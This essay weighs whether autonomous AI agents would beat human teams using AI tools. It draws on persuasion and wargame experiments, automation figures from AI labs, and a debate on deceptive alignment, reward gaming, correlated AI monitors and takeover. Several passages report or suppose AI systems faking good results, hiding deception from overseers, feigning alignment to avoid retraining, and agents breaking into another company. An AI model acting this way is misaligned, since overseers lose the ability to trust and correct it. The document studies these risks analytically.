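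Reviewers gave the two papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. They objected to poorly chosen data, conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and writing that was very hard to understand. One reviewer described a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful signals to the claim that no useful signal existed.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but the agents otherwise did the engineering themselves. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

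The agents made their worst mistakes when deciding what to do next. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within 14 hours, and never fundamentally changed course in the remaining 110 hours. Instead, it argued that the kind of solution it had looked for did not exist. Both finished with more than half their running budget unused.

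The agents could also use an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft in 15 rounds of revision. It raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded only by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Strategic reasoning requires changing a plan when the evidence goes against it, and the agents changed only details. A human supervisor who read the same reviews might have told them on the second day to start again.

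Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approaches, which they had worked on for months rather than days. The study's core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, of *AI as Normal Technology*, and discloses that some members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But the team repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software and found many of the same faults. This time the agent spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

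These results fit the contrast between engineer and chief executive better than the vending machine results do, but they don't show that the contrast will last. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in training. An agent would then get feedback after each draft instead of waiting years for the field's judgment, which would ease the problem in Claim 4. Nobody yet knows whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper, because both papers they saw were bad.

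### Opponents who adapt

METR's software tasks, *AutoVend* and the research questions do not include an opponent who adapts to the agent. When a long task has a clear criterion of success, an agent can build on each completed step. For example, a program that passes its tests today will normally pass them tomorrow. An opponent who adapts can make earlier steps useless, so a pricing strategy that worked last month may fail once a competitor understands it. The opponent can also deliberately concede something to draw the agent into a mistake.

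Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three language models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, so each had to anticipate the other. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

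The models showed several skills that a strategist needs. When the stakes were low, 84% of Claude's actions matched what it had announced. At the middle levels of escalation, 70% of its actions were more aggressive than announced. Its opponents had a record of these mismatches but failed to adapt.

The models' success depended heavily on whether a crisis had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In two other games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of backing down and lost to it soon afterward. Both times, GPT-5.2 chose an extreme escalation, and a rule that simulated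 accidents raised it to all-out nuclear war.

Anyone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have badly misjudged it. But only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed to the change, and 21 games is a small sample. All three models are also older than the best systems of late 2026.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The models sometimes reduced their aggression, but they never gave anything up for a later gain, whereas the chess program in Barak and Edelman's example sacrifices its queen. GPT-5.2's long restraint before a sudden attack had an effect similar to such a sacrifice, though Payne couldn't tell whether the model had planned it. A strategist that won't concede anything would be dangerous in a crisis and probably poor at forming alliances, since allies usually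 want something in return.

The models played only against one another, so the games don't measure how they would do against human leaders with AI advisers. The scoring also let a model win through nuclear threats or limited nuclear attacks, which most human governments would regard as a disaster even if they gained territory. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but that doesn't show whether the models or the experts would have got more of what they wanted.

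### Persuasion against expert humans

Barak and Edelman were sceptical that extra intelligence helps much with social manipulation, remarking that anyone who has tried to get a bone from a dog or a toy from a child knows how little it helps. Several experiments now allow a comparison between adults.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) arranged 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the three experiments on political opinions, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The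 table compares each group's effect with that of a neutral chat on another topic.

| Human persuaders | Average change in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still led by 4.1 points. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

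This is strong evidence against Barak and Edelman's scepticism, at least for short text conversations. But the AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from speed. It averaged 294 words a message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, it was about as persuasive as very good debaters with coaching, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

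The human persuaders also had no AI tools during the conversations. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-written text. A canvasser who could send an AI's messages would presumably have matched the AI, just as a chess player can match a program by copying its moves. A tool that checked claims as they arrived might also help listeners, but the experiments didn't test this.

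When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the experiment. To have lasting political influence, an agent would therefore probably have to keep talking to people. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but the researchers didn't test them.

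Sustained manipulation would differ from these experiments in other ways. The participants had volunteered for paid studies, didn't know whether they were talking to an AI, and risked at most £1. They had no colleagues to consult and no reason to think the other side was an enemy. An agent trying to take control would face people who compared notes and became more suspicious after each attempt. But it might also have months to gain someone's trust, which none of the persuaders in these experiments had. An agent that wanted just an official's password would need the official to stay persuaded for only a few minutes.

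## Speed, numbers and the cost of keeping a human in charge

Much of the AI's lead in the persuasion experiments seems to have come from how fast it wrote. An agent could have that advantage over a team of people using AI tools even if it planned no better than the people in charge. It could also work without breaks, run many copies of itself, and pass information between them easily. The team's AI tools can do these things too, so these abilities would give an agent an advantage mainly when the team has to wait for a person.

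Someone who works 40 hours a week is working 24% of the time, so an agent that works at the same pace without stopping gets 4.2 times as much done. A team's AI tools can also run all night, but a decision that needs a person at six in the evening may have to wait until nine the next morning. People can work in shifts, as hospital staff do, though each shift has to brief the next.

The faster an AI system thinks, the more work it would lose by waiting for a human decision. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a possible future system that takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At the top of that range, the system could do 100 days' worth of human work while a committee deliberated for one day.

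### How many copies could run at once

Grace objects that people often credit a single clever system with the achievements of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She expects a somewhat superhuman system to contribute a lot to one such project at most. This objection is much weaker if very many copies of the system can run at once.

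In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky estimates how large those numbers could be. He imagines that around 2036 a developer trains one system that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training it takes about 10^30 arithmetic operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the running time that the same amount of computation would buy:

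10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for about a year each, a workforce that Karnofsky puts at 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The number that could run at once depends on how long training took. Computers that took a year to train the model could run about 300 million copies at once, and a larger set that took only 100 days could run more than a billion.

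Karnofsky's figures are very uncertain. He bases them on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation human-level AI would need, but his running cost is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate and changing nothing else would cut the number of copies to about 30 million, though he notes that using all the report's central assumptions would give more copies than his own do. A developer might also have spent its whole budget renting computers for training, but a system this useful would probably attract more money. Organising hundreds of millions of new workers within a year would be difficult even if they were all competent.

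Amodei gives a more recent and much lower number of copies. He writes that the computers used to train his imagined system could run millions of copies of it, which matches the projected size of computing clusters in about 2027. His copies are also faster than people, so a million of them working at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million people. At the upper end of his range, five million copies at 100 times human speed would do the work of 500 million people, which is close to Karnofsky's estimate.

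Today's numbers are far smaller. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human labour. Before June, they had worked fewer hours than people did.

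Carl Shulman, who discussed the estimate with Karnofsky, points out in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* that anyone can copy software freely, but running more copies takes more hardware, which costs money. People would own the hardware at first, so the copies would be working for them, and a large population of AI systems would strengthen the human side. Karnofsky concludes that these numbers could threaten civilisation because he assumes that the AI systems coordinate against humans, including most of the systems that people try to use for help. An agent that broke away alone would start with only the computers it could break into, rent or persuade human allies to rent. Karnofsky thinks even that might be enough if people had deliberately used little of the world's computing power for AI, because the agent would then have few competitors for the rest.

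Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude-based agents worked in parallel to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. They proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with each other. The agents closed 97% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had closed in about a week. But the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as two people work in a week, so much of their lead may come from the number of agents. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring method.

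Copies of one model are also likely to have similar goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their best one to three models, about ten minds would decide almost everything. An agent might therefore cooperate with its copies more easily than people cooperate with one another. But the copies would also have the same weaknesses, so a trick like the one that beat KataGo would work against all of them.

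### What it costs to wait for a person

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows how much the slow part of a job limits the whole. Suppose that people keep a share h of the work, measured by how long it took before AI, and that AI does the rest s times as fast as people did. The whole job then speeds up by

speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s).

An agent working without people has an h of zero, so its speed-up is s. This makes it 1 + h(s − 1) times as fast as the team, where h is the team's value. The table applies this to a project that would take 1,000 hours without AI, with s = 100. The agent finishes it in 10 hours.

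| Human share of the work | Team's total time (hours) | Team's speed-up | How many times faster the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 505 | 2 | 50 |
| 10% | 109 | 9 | 11 |
| 1% | 20 | 50 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 91 | 1.1 |

Grace argues that relying on a tool is little disadvantage for large, rare decisions, which fits the bottom row. If a board spends one hour choosing a plan and AI tools do everything else, the agent finishes only an hour sooner. Grace also suggests that tool AI might do most large, one-off tasks, such as advanced science. But researchers constantly decide what to try next, and if those decisions make up 10% of the work, an agent that makes them equally well finishes in less than a tenth of the time.

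As AI gets faster, a team must also leave a smaller share of the work to people to stay close to the agent's speed. If people keep 1% of the work, the agent is twice as fast as the team when AI works 100 times as fast as people, and 11 times as fast as the team when AI works 1,000 times as fast as people.

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, is an extreme case. The essayist Gwern uses it in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* to show how much a human overseer can slow decisions. If the overseer causes half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can at most double the speed. Trading firms therefore leave people out of most decisions, and when a program goes wrong, the firms may struggle to find the fault before losses grow. But a reader who works in the industry noted that these programs, although highly autonomous, can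 take only a narrow range of actions. People keep some control by setting the limits beforehand.

Keeping people in charge slows a job only when the job has to wait for them. Drexler proposes that leaders approve fast responses in advance, so that their share of the work is done before an emergency starts. This helps only in emergencies they have foreseen.

People can also supervise several agents at once, and a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more. This raises each person's output without making any single job finish sooner. A company that competes on total output could do well this way, but a government under attack would care more about how long each response took.

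### Whether competition favours agents

Gwern argues that competition will push people to replace tools with agents. As AI improves, the person using it causes a growing share of the remaining delay, so replacing them eventually becomes worthwhile even if the AI is worse in some respects. Users also want results more than advice. For example, a driver who asks for the best route wants to get to the destination without having to drive.

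Gwern also expects people to become less useful as overseers. Drivers who always follow directions lose the skill to check them, and in time an overseer may cause more errors than they correct. He cites advanced chess, where he thinks human mistakes were increasingly deciding games by about 2007, earlier than the freestyle tournaments suggest. He accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow how quickly agents are adopted, "but the pressure will always be there".

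His second argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. Statisticians gain from similar choices. If they check a trial's results as they come in, they can often stop after a fraction of the observations that a fixed trial would need. An agent can also do whatever a tool does, by giving answers and taking no other action, so it should do at least as well as the tool, provided it has learned when not to act.

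But many of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the computation or during training. A system that decides how long to think about a question gains no power over the outside world by doing so. His second argument therefore gives developers a reason to build some agent-like machinery into their best tools, but it doesn't show that those tools would have to run a company or an army.

Barak replied in online comments that he doesn't dispute that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't insist on keeping a human in every loop. He thinks tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He also thinks the best way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict fixed data. Training can involve trillions of small adjustments, and a developer can't make that many if each has to wait for the model to act and receive a reward. He compared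 the predictor inside GPT-3.5 to a forklift, writing that it took 99.9% of the computation and that a light "adapter" turned it into a useful chatbot.

Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the 99.9% is out of date. If Barak is still right about where most of the intelligence comes from, people's tools could be as intelligent as any agent, which supports the critics. But a light adapter also takes little computation to add. Another commenter told Barak that such predictors are very easy to turn into agents, and that competition encourages people to do it. Barak therefore answers Gwern's claim about intelligence better than Gwern's claim about economics, which Barak mostly accepts.

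A tool might even recommend that people use it as an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes people asking a tool for the best plan that their resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to let it do the work. AI companies are already trying to build agents because users want them and because it makes business sense, according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

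### Handing over without a conflict

Software companies now provide evidence of how people respond when AI produces more work than they can check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output, measured in pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

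The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI tools raised that number by about 46%. The number of developers also grew, so total pull requests more than tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
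|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Given written comments by a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |

The company let about a third of the changes through without human review rather than limit output to what its reviewers could handle. Reviewers approved many of the other changes without comment. The researchers saw no obvious harm, since developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how easy the code will be to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and put no limit on its use, so other companies may have moved more slowly.

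Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that developers turn to AI reviewers because they have too many pull requests. Most still keep some control, and 89% check whether the AI's comments on the code they review are valid. Between 39% and 46% use AI to draft review comments that a person then handles, while 13% to 23% let AI produce comments autonomously.

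Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck, and that an AI reviewer now reads every proposed change before it enters the company's code. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A person in that position could hardly take over from the AI at short notice.

The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to the company's own index of research automation. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, explains that AI leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. This is one step below full autonomy on the index's scale, and the company found no area in which Claude worked with full autonomy. Anthropic drew these figures from its own records and used its own models for the ratings, so outsiders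 can't yet check them. It plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

People also see very little of what these agents do. Anthropic analysed more than a billion of their decisions from August. Spending one minute on each would have taken about 100,000 full-time staff the whole month. Automated monitors check the decisions instead, and they blocked about one in 47,000. Mint reports that a second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review and passes about 50 to people. The supervisors therefore depend on AI tools to select what they review.

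OpenAI's figures show that agents still need people for much of their work. In the six months before the company's September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say how long these interventions took, and by Amdahl's law that time limits how much AI can speed up the whole task. If a person did ten minutes of a six-hour task, or about 3%, and AI did the rest 100 times as fast as a person would, an agent that needed no help would finish almost four times as fast as an agent working with that person. But current agents that need the help might not finish at all without it.

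A company's human-tool team can disappear this way without any AI system acting against the company. People stop doing the work themselves, read less and less of it, and eventually let AI decide which parts they should read. As the tools become more accurate, people have less reason to overrule them and less practice at knowing when they should. A chief executive who approves every recommendation is only formally in charge. The firm could then keep up with its AI-run competitors, but only because people had stopped making the decisions, which would make it hardly different from the all-AI firm in Barak and Edelman's comparison.

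People have handed the most work to AI where someone can test the results, but so far they have kept strategic decisions for themselves. High-level planning makes up a very small fraction of what OpenAI's research agents write, and people there still set the research priorities. Anthropic tested Claude models on smaller decisions of this kind by asking what they would do next at 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had gone off course. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, judged the suggestion of Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. It still seems worth waiting for people's decisions when they are at their best, though their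 lead may not last.

Distrust may also slow the handover. Grace calls AI systems "intrinsically untrustworthy" as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to predict how they will behave. Even a perfectly loyal system is less attractive to employers if nobody can verify its loyalty. She expects employers to prefer people with tools where trust matters and an agent's advantage is small. But the effect of distrust is limited, since the software company's reviewers gave way within a year under only the pressure of a productivity target.

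People can still take back some control. In July 2026, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service that it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it also restricted work on its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power given to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers shifted about 85% of the freed computing power to other models.

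### Delays that agents can't avoid

Amdahl's law applies to agents too. Neither people nor AI can speed up every step of a plan, and the remaining steps limit how quickly it can be finished. Anthropic suggests that chip factories and electricity grids may come to limit AI progress more than intelligence does. A more intelligent agent also can't observe the effects of decades of drug use any sooner, or bring forward an election date set by the constitution.

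If a fifth of the 1,000-hour project consists of physical experiments that nobody can speed up, and people again keep 10% of the work, the agent needs 208 hours and the team needs 307. The agent is then only about 1.5 times as fast as the team, compared with 11 times without the experiments. In work with long physical delays, such as building a power station, a team could consult its tools for weeks and hardly fall behind.

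An agent could avoid many of these delays by choosing tasks that involve little physical waiting, such as breaking into computers, trading shares and persuading people by text. Institutions may also slow people more than they slow an agent, which could ignore the law. A government, for example, may need a court order or a vote before it can seize a data centre.

An agent that wanted lasting control would eventually have to keep its own computers powered and repaired. That requires either many cooperative people or factories and robots, which take time to build. Karnofsky expects hostile AI systems to wait for years if necessary, doing useful work while people build the robots and connect AI to weapons. People would then have plenty of time to consult their AI tools, but no obvious reason to think they were in a contest.

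## Whether humans could rely on their AI tools in a conflict

The fourth premise of the limited-advantage case is that people's AI tools would keep working for them. Without it, having time to consult the tools doesn't help. The main objection to this premise comes from a long comment on Barak and Edelman's essay. The comment appears to be by Paul Christiano, since its writer mentions spending four years on experimental work at OpenAI. Christiano did research there after his doctorate in 2017 and eventually ran the language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021).

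Christiano agrees with much of the essay. He expects AI to be strongest at short, well-defined decisions, and he thinks deliberately focusing on narrow systems could delay when misalignment becomes fatal, though not indefinitely. But he objects to the essay's optimism about defence. If AI systems are superhuman at short tasks, people will need AI help to contain other AI systems. If misalignment is widespread, the systems meant to defend people might help disempower them instead.

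Edelman asked whether this assumed that the defending systems had long-term goals that led them to cooperate against humanity. Christiano said it did. If all the most effective systems had such goals and could get what they wanted by acting together, the conflict would be between those systems and everyone else. People would therefore need some AI systems that were about as capable but had no such goals. The strategy-stealing assumption, which supposes that people have aligned AI, also depends on their having such systems.

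People already rely on AI to oversee AI, as Anthropic does with its automated monitors. How dangerous this is depends heavily on whether the tools would fail together. Suppose five tools guard a system, each has a 10% chance of helping an attacker, and one tool that doesn't is enough to raise the alarm. If they fail independently, all five fail in one case in 100,000. If they are copies of one model and always behave alike, all five fail in one case in ten, and adding more copies doesn't help.

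### Correcting failures too late

Christiano describes two ways in which developers could accidentally give their tools long-term goals. In one, an AI programmer knows a great deal about code but understands the business no better than a person does. Its developers could judge its work by reading the code and the AI's explanation, or by running the code and seeing what users report in the first hour. They usually learn more by running the code, especially once the AI is too skilled for them to follow, so competition favours judging by results. But a system rewarded for good results can also earn rewards by making bad results look good.

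Developers would discover some of this deception weeks or months later, and might use those cases to train the system not to repeat it. The system could then learn to be honest, or it could learn to avoid only the deceptions that people eventually discover, and training would reward both equally. If it learned to avoid discovery, its behavior would now depend on what people might find out months later, although its developers had wanted only good code. Christiano fears that if developers keep training away every failure they can correct, only the failures they can't correct will remain, such as a permanent loss of control. He compares this to overfitting, because the training tests whether anyone noticed something bad rather than whether the system did it.

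The later developers penalise a system for the effects of its actions, the further ahead training pushes it to look. If they penalise it only for effects that appear within a day, training gives it no direct incentive to consider effects next week. If they penalise it in July for something it did in January, it has an incentive to look six months ahead.

Selection could have the same effect without any training on the discovered cases. In Christiano's example, 95% of systems have short-term goals and cheat whenever they would benefit immediately, while 5% have long-term goals and behave well for now. Developers who reject every system they catch will be left with the 5%. But this example includes no honest systems. Suppose instead that of 100 systems, 60 are honest, 35 cheat and get caught, and 5 would cheat only when nobody could stop them. Rejecting the 35 reduces the visible failure rate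 to zero, while the dangerous share rises from 5% to about 8%. The developers' tools would be much better on average, but the developers could learn nothing about the 8% from their tools' clean record.

In 2022, Christiano said he would "wildly guess" that there was a 40% chance that deception would seriously reduce the usefulness of AI if developers kept using roughly the same techniques. This would be much less severe than an AI takeover.

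Edelman doubted that the problem could grow so far without people acting on it. Hiding deception almost perfectly would be very difficult even for a superhuman system, so he expected some of the harm to become visible and alarm people. He also expected much of the harm to fall on employers. A company with a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts suffers itself, so it takes expensive precautions, whereas polluters can ignore climate change because other people suffer most of the damage. He was very unsure about this, and granted that the opposing argument would be convincing if the harm fell almost entirely on outsiders.

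The restrictions OpenAI imposed on its own work after the Hugging Face break-in fit Christiano's expectation. But he also expected people to notice failures and find them harmful. He thought businesses could usually make a common failure disappear quickly with more training, without knowing whether the system had become honest. Another commenter compared this to the overuse of antibiotics, where each prescription seems sensible while resistance spreads. Leaks would protect people only if developers treated them as a warning of undiscovered failures and delayed using the system while they investigated.

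### Having separate systems check one another

Barak's answer was to divide the work among several AI systems. In his version of a software company, one system proposes a feature and names the measure it should improve, such as how fast a page loads. Another writes the code, and others test it, release it and evaluate the results. Each has its own training data and its own objective, so the system that tests the code is rewarded for finding bugs made by the system that wrote it. None of them has the job of pleasing the managers in the long run.

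Christiano expected companies to work this way and was fairly optimistic that it would succeed somewhat beyond human ability. He was less sure it would work across a large gap in expertise. He compared the managers to people who know nothing about software overseeing the senior engineers building Amazon, when the engineers care only about looking good that day. He thought laypeople can rely on experts because trust builds up over long periods, not because laypeople could settle an argument between two senior engineers. He also doubted that developers could train the systems separately, since each one has to work alongside the others.

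Barak accepted that two systems that train together can both drift away from what people want. In his example, one language model learns to predict the scores people would give to answers, and another learns to produce answers with high predicted scores. The scores people actually give rise at first but fall with too much training. If the first model is right about 999 answers in 1,000 but wildly overrates the other one, a system that picks answers at random will get an inflated score once in 1,000 attempts, while a system that searches for the highest score will get one every time. Barak therefore preferred to give each system a concrete, measurable goal rather than simply set the programmer and the tester against each other.

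### Behaving well to protect a goal

Christiano's other mechanism is known as deceptive alignment. Suppose a system acquires a long-term goal during training and understands that training changes systems that score badly. It then has a reason to score well, because it would stop pursuing its current goal if training replaced it. The same reasoning applies to almost any long-term goal, but very few short-term goals lead to equally good scores, and the obvious one is to score well. Training on short tasks might therefore produce a system with a long-term goal, even though no task rewarded one.

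The system would only need to be capable enough to follow this argument, not good at long-range planning. Testing its behaviour wouldn't expose it, because it would do whatever scored best as long as it thought it was in training. Christiano called the idea speculative but plausible. He gave about a 25% chance that it would become a serious problem soon enough to matter and would resist simple fixes.

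Edelman agreed that it was plausible, but thought most predictions about what training favours were probably inaccurate. He also gave two reasons to expect a better outcome. First, if a system keeps its goal in a separate part of its network, developers might be able to discourage that part from developing long-term goals. Second, training should favour a system whose goal is simply to do the task, because it should score better. Training can improve it over many tasks, while a system with another goal has to work out how to score well on each one.

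His most important reply was that deceptive alignment "needs to happen all the time" for Hypothesis 2 to be true. Hypothesis 2 is the claim that only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful. If deceptive alignment happens only sometimes, people will also have capable tools without hidden goals. Christiano agreed that this would be much better, and thought it more likely. But people might be unable to tell which systems have hidden goals. A general who knows that a fifth of the army will defect, but not which fifth, can't safely use all of the loyal four-fifths. The two mechanisms could also combine. If systems that pursue only high scores keep faking their results, developers may prefer systems that always behave well, including those that do so to protect a hidden goal.

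Other estimates vary widely. evhub (2022) argued in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* that deceptive alignment is the default outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI, while an entrant in an essay contest put its likelihood below 1%. Christiano put the overall risk of an AI takeover at 10–20%, lower than his figure for either mechanism, because people might still solve a serious problem in time.

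### Building tools without long-term goals

To refute Hypothesis 2, Barak and Edelman need only show that some powerful AI systems will lack long-term goals. Their Claim 2 is that people may be able to extract systems without long-term goals from systems that have them. Christiano replied that nobody knew how to do this even in principle, and he didn't consider AlphaZero's influence on Stockfish a successful example. Edelman then conceded that extraction was more likely than not to be extremely hard. Developers in 2026 mostly make tools by giving a general model a limited job, which would leave any hidden goal in place.

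Claim 5 is that some powerful systems will be trained on short-term objectives. For example, a language model that learns to predict the next word is scored immediately on each prediction. By Barak's rough rule, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 100 billion training steps. If each step took an hour to score, running them in sequence would take about 11 million years.

As of 2026, Claim 5 describes only part of how developers train their best models. They still begin with next-word prediction, but since 2024 they have added much more reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Christiano had pointed out that a little of this later training might be enough to direct a model towards a distant goal, because a model that has learned to predict text already understands a good deal about how events unfold over years. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* repeats one researcher's odds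 from early 2024 for different routes to catastrophic misalignment: 5–10% for enlarging next-word predictors alone, and 20–25% for rewarding systems for results on enough tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that short-horizon tools would be safer and that current training is moving away from them.

Claim 6 is that a long-term goal will consistently emerge from short-term training only if it has some causal link, or at least a lasting correlation, with the training objective. Barak and Edelman illustrate this with a model that writes "blah" repeatedly. The first few repetitions are very hard to predict, but after about ten the next "blah" is almost certain. Suppose the model's penalty for surprise is 3 points for an ordinary word, 10 for each of the first ten "blahs", and almost nothing for the rest. Over 1,000 words,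 the penalty is 3,000 points for ordinary prose and about 100 for the "blahs". A model with the goal of minimizing its total penalty would therefore write nonsense, but GPT-3 doesn't, because its training scored each word separately on text that people had written.

This is good evidence that a model doesn't automatically try to maximise its total score. But deceptive alignment is compatible with Claim 6, since it supplies a causal link in which the system scores well because doing so protects its goal. The example also applies less well to a model rewarded for completing whole tasks, because training can teach such a model to accept a small loss early on for a larger gain later.

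Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested whether a shorter training horizon prevents this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action at step t gets credit for later rewards as well as its own:

credit = r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

An agent can therefore learn to spend one step making later rewards easier to get. Their method, called MONA, gives each action credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, a(t), which reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later:

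credit = r(t) + a(t).

Under MONA, the agent can still follow a long plan, but the foresight comes from the overseer. The researchers tried MONA on two-step tasks with language models and on longer tasks in simple grid worlds, where an agent could tamper with a sensor. Ordinary training led agents to cheat over several steps, and MONA prevented this even when the overseer couldn't detect the cheating.

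This supports Claim 6, because the same kinds of system stopped using cheats that take several steps when their training no longer rewarded them. The method also offers a way around Christiano's first mechanism, as long as developers don't penalise the system for failures they discover months afterwards. But the tasks were small, and they tested for cheating that training rewards, not for good behaviour that a system adopts to protect a goal it already has. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told Filan (2025) that the method doesn't prevent all bad behaviour, since an agent may still seek approval by bad means within a single step.

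MONA could also put a team at a disadvantage. An overseer can approve only steps whose value they recognise, so the agent may never learn a good move that looks pointless to them. A rival that trained its systems on results alone could still learn such moves. The size of the disadvantage depends on how often incomprehensible strategies work outside games, which is disputed. If they rarely do, as Barak and Edelman believe, people give up little by training their tools with MONA.

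Grace also doubts that developers have much reason to give AI systems very long-term goals, because people often plan years ahead but rarely a century ahead. She points out that someone who cares most about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to become a better player. Tools with such short-term goals would have no reason to plan a takeover, but they might not resist one either. A tool whose only goal is a high next score has a reason to help whoever controls the scoring, so an agent that seized control of the scoring might gain the tools as well.

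### Checking advice

A tool that only gives advice can still work against its users by recommending a plan that serves someone else. People could guard against this by checking the plan, which is often much easier than devising one. In Barak's example, managers may not understand an engineer's new code, but they can measure whether it makes a page load faster.

A company's board can't check a plan by examining possible outcomes if the plan works only through a long series of moves and replies. If a competitor has five possible replies in each of ten rounds, events could unfold in nearly 10 million ways. The board could examine a few hundred of them and still miss the one that ruins the company.

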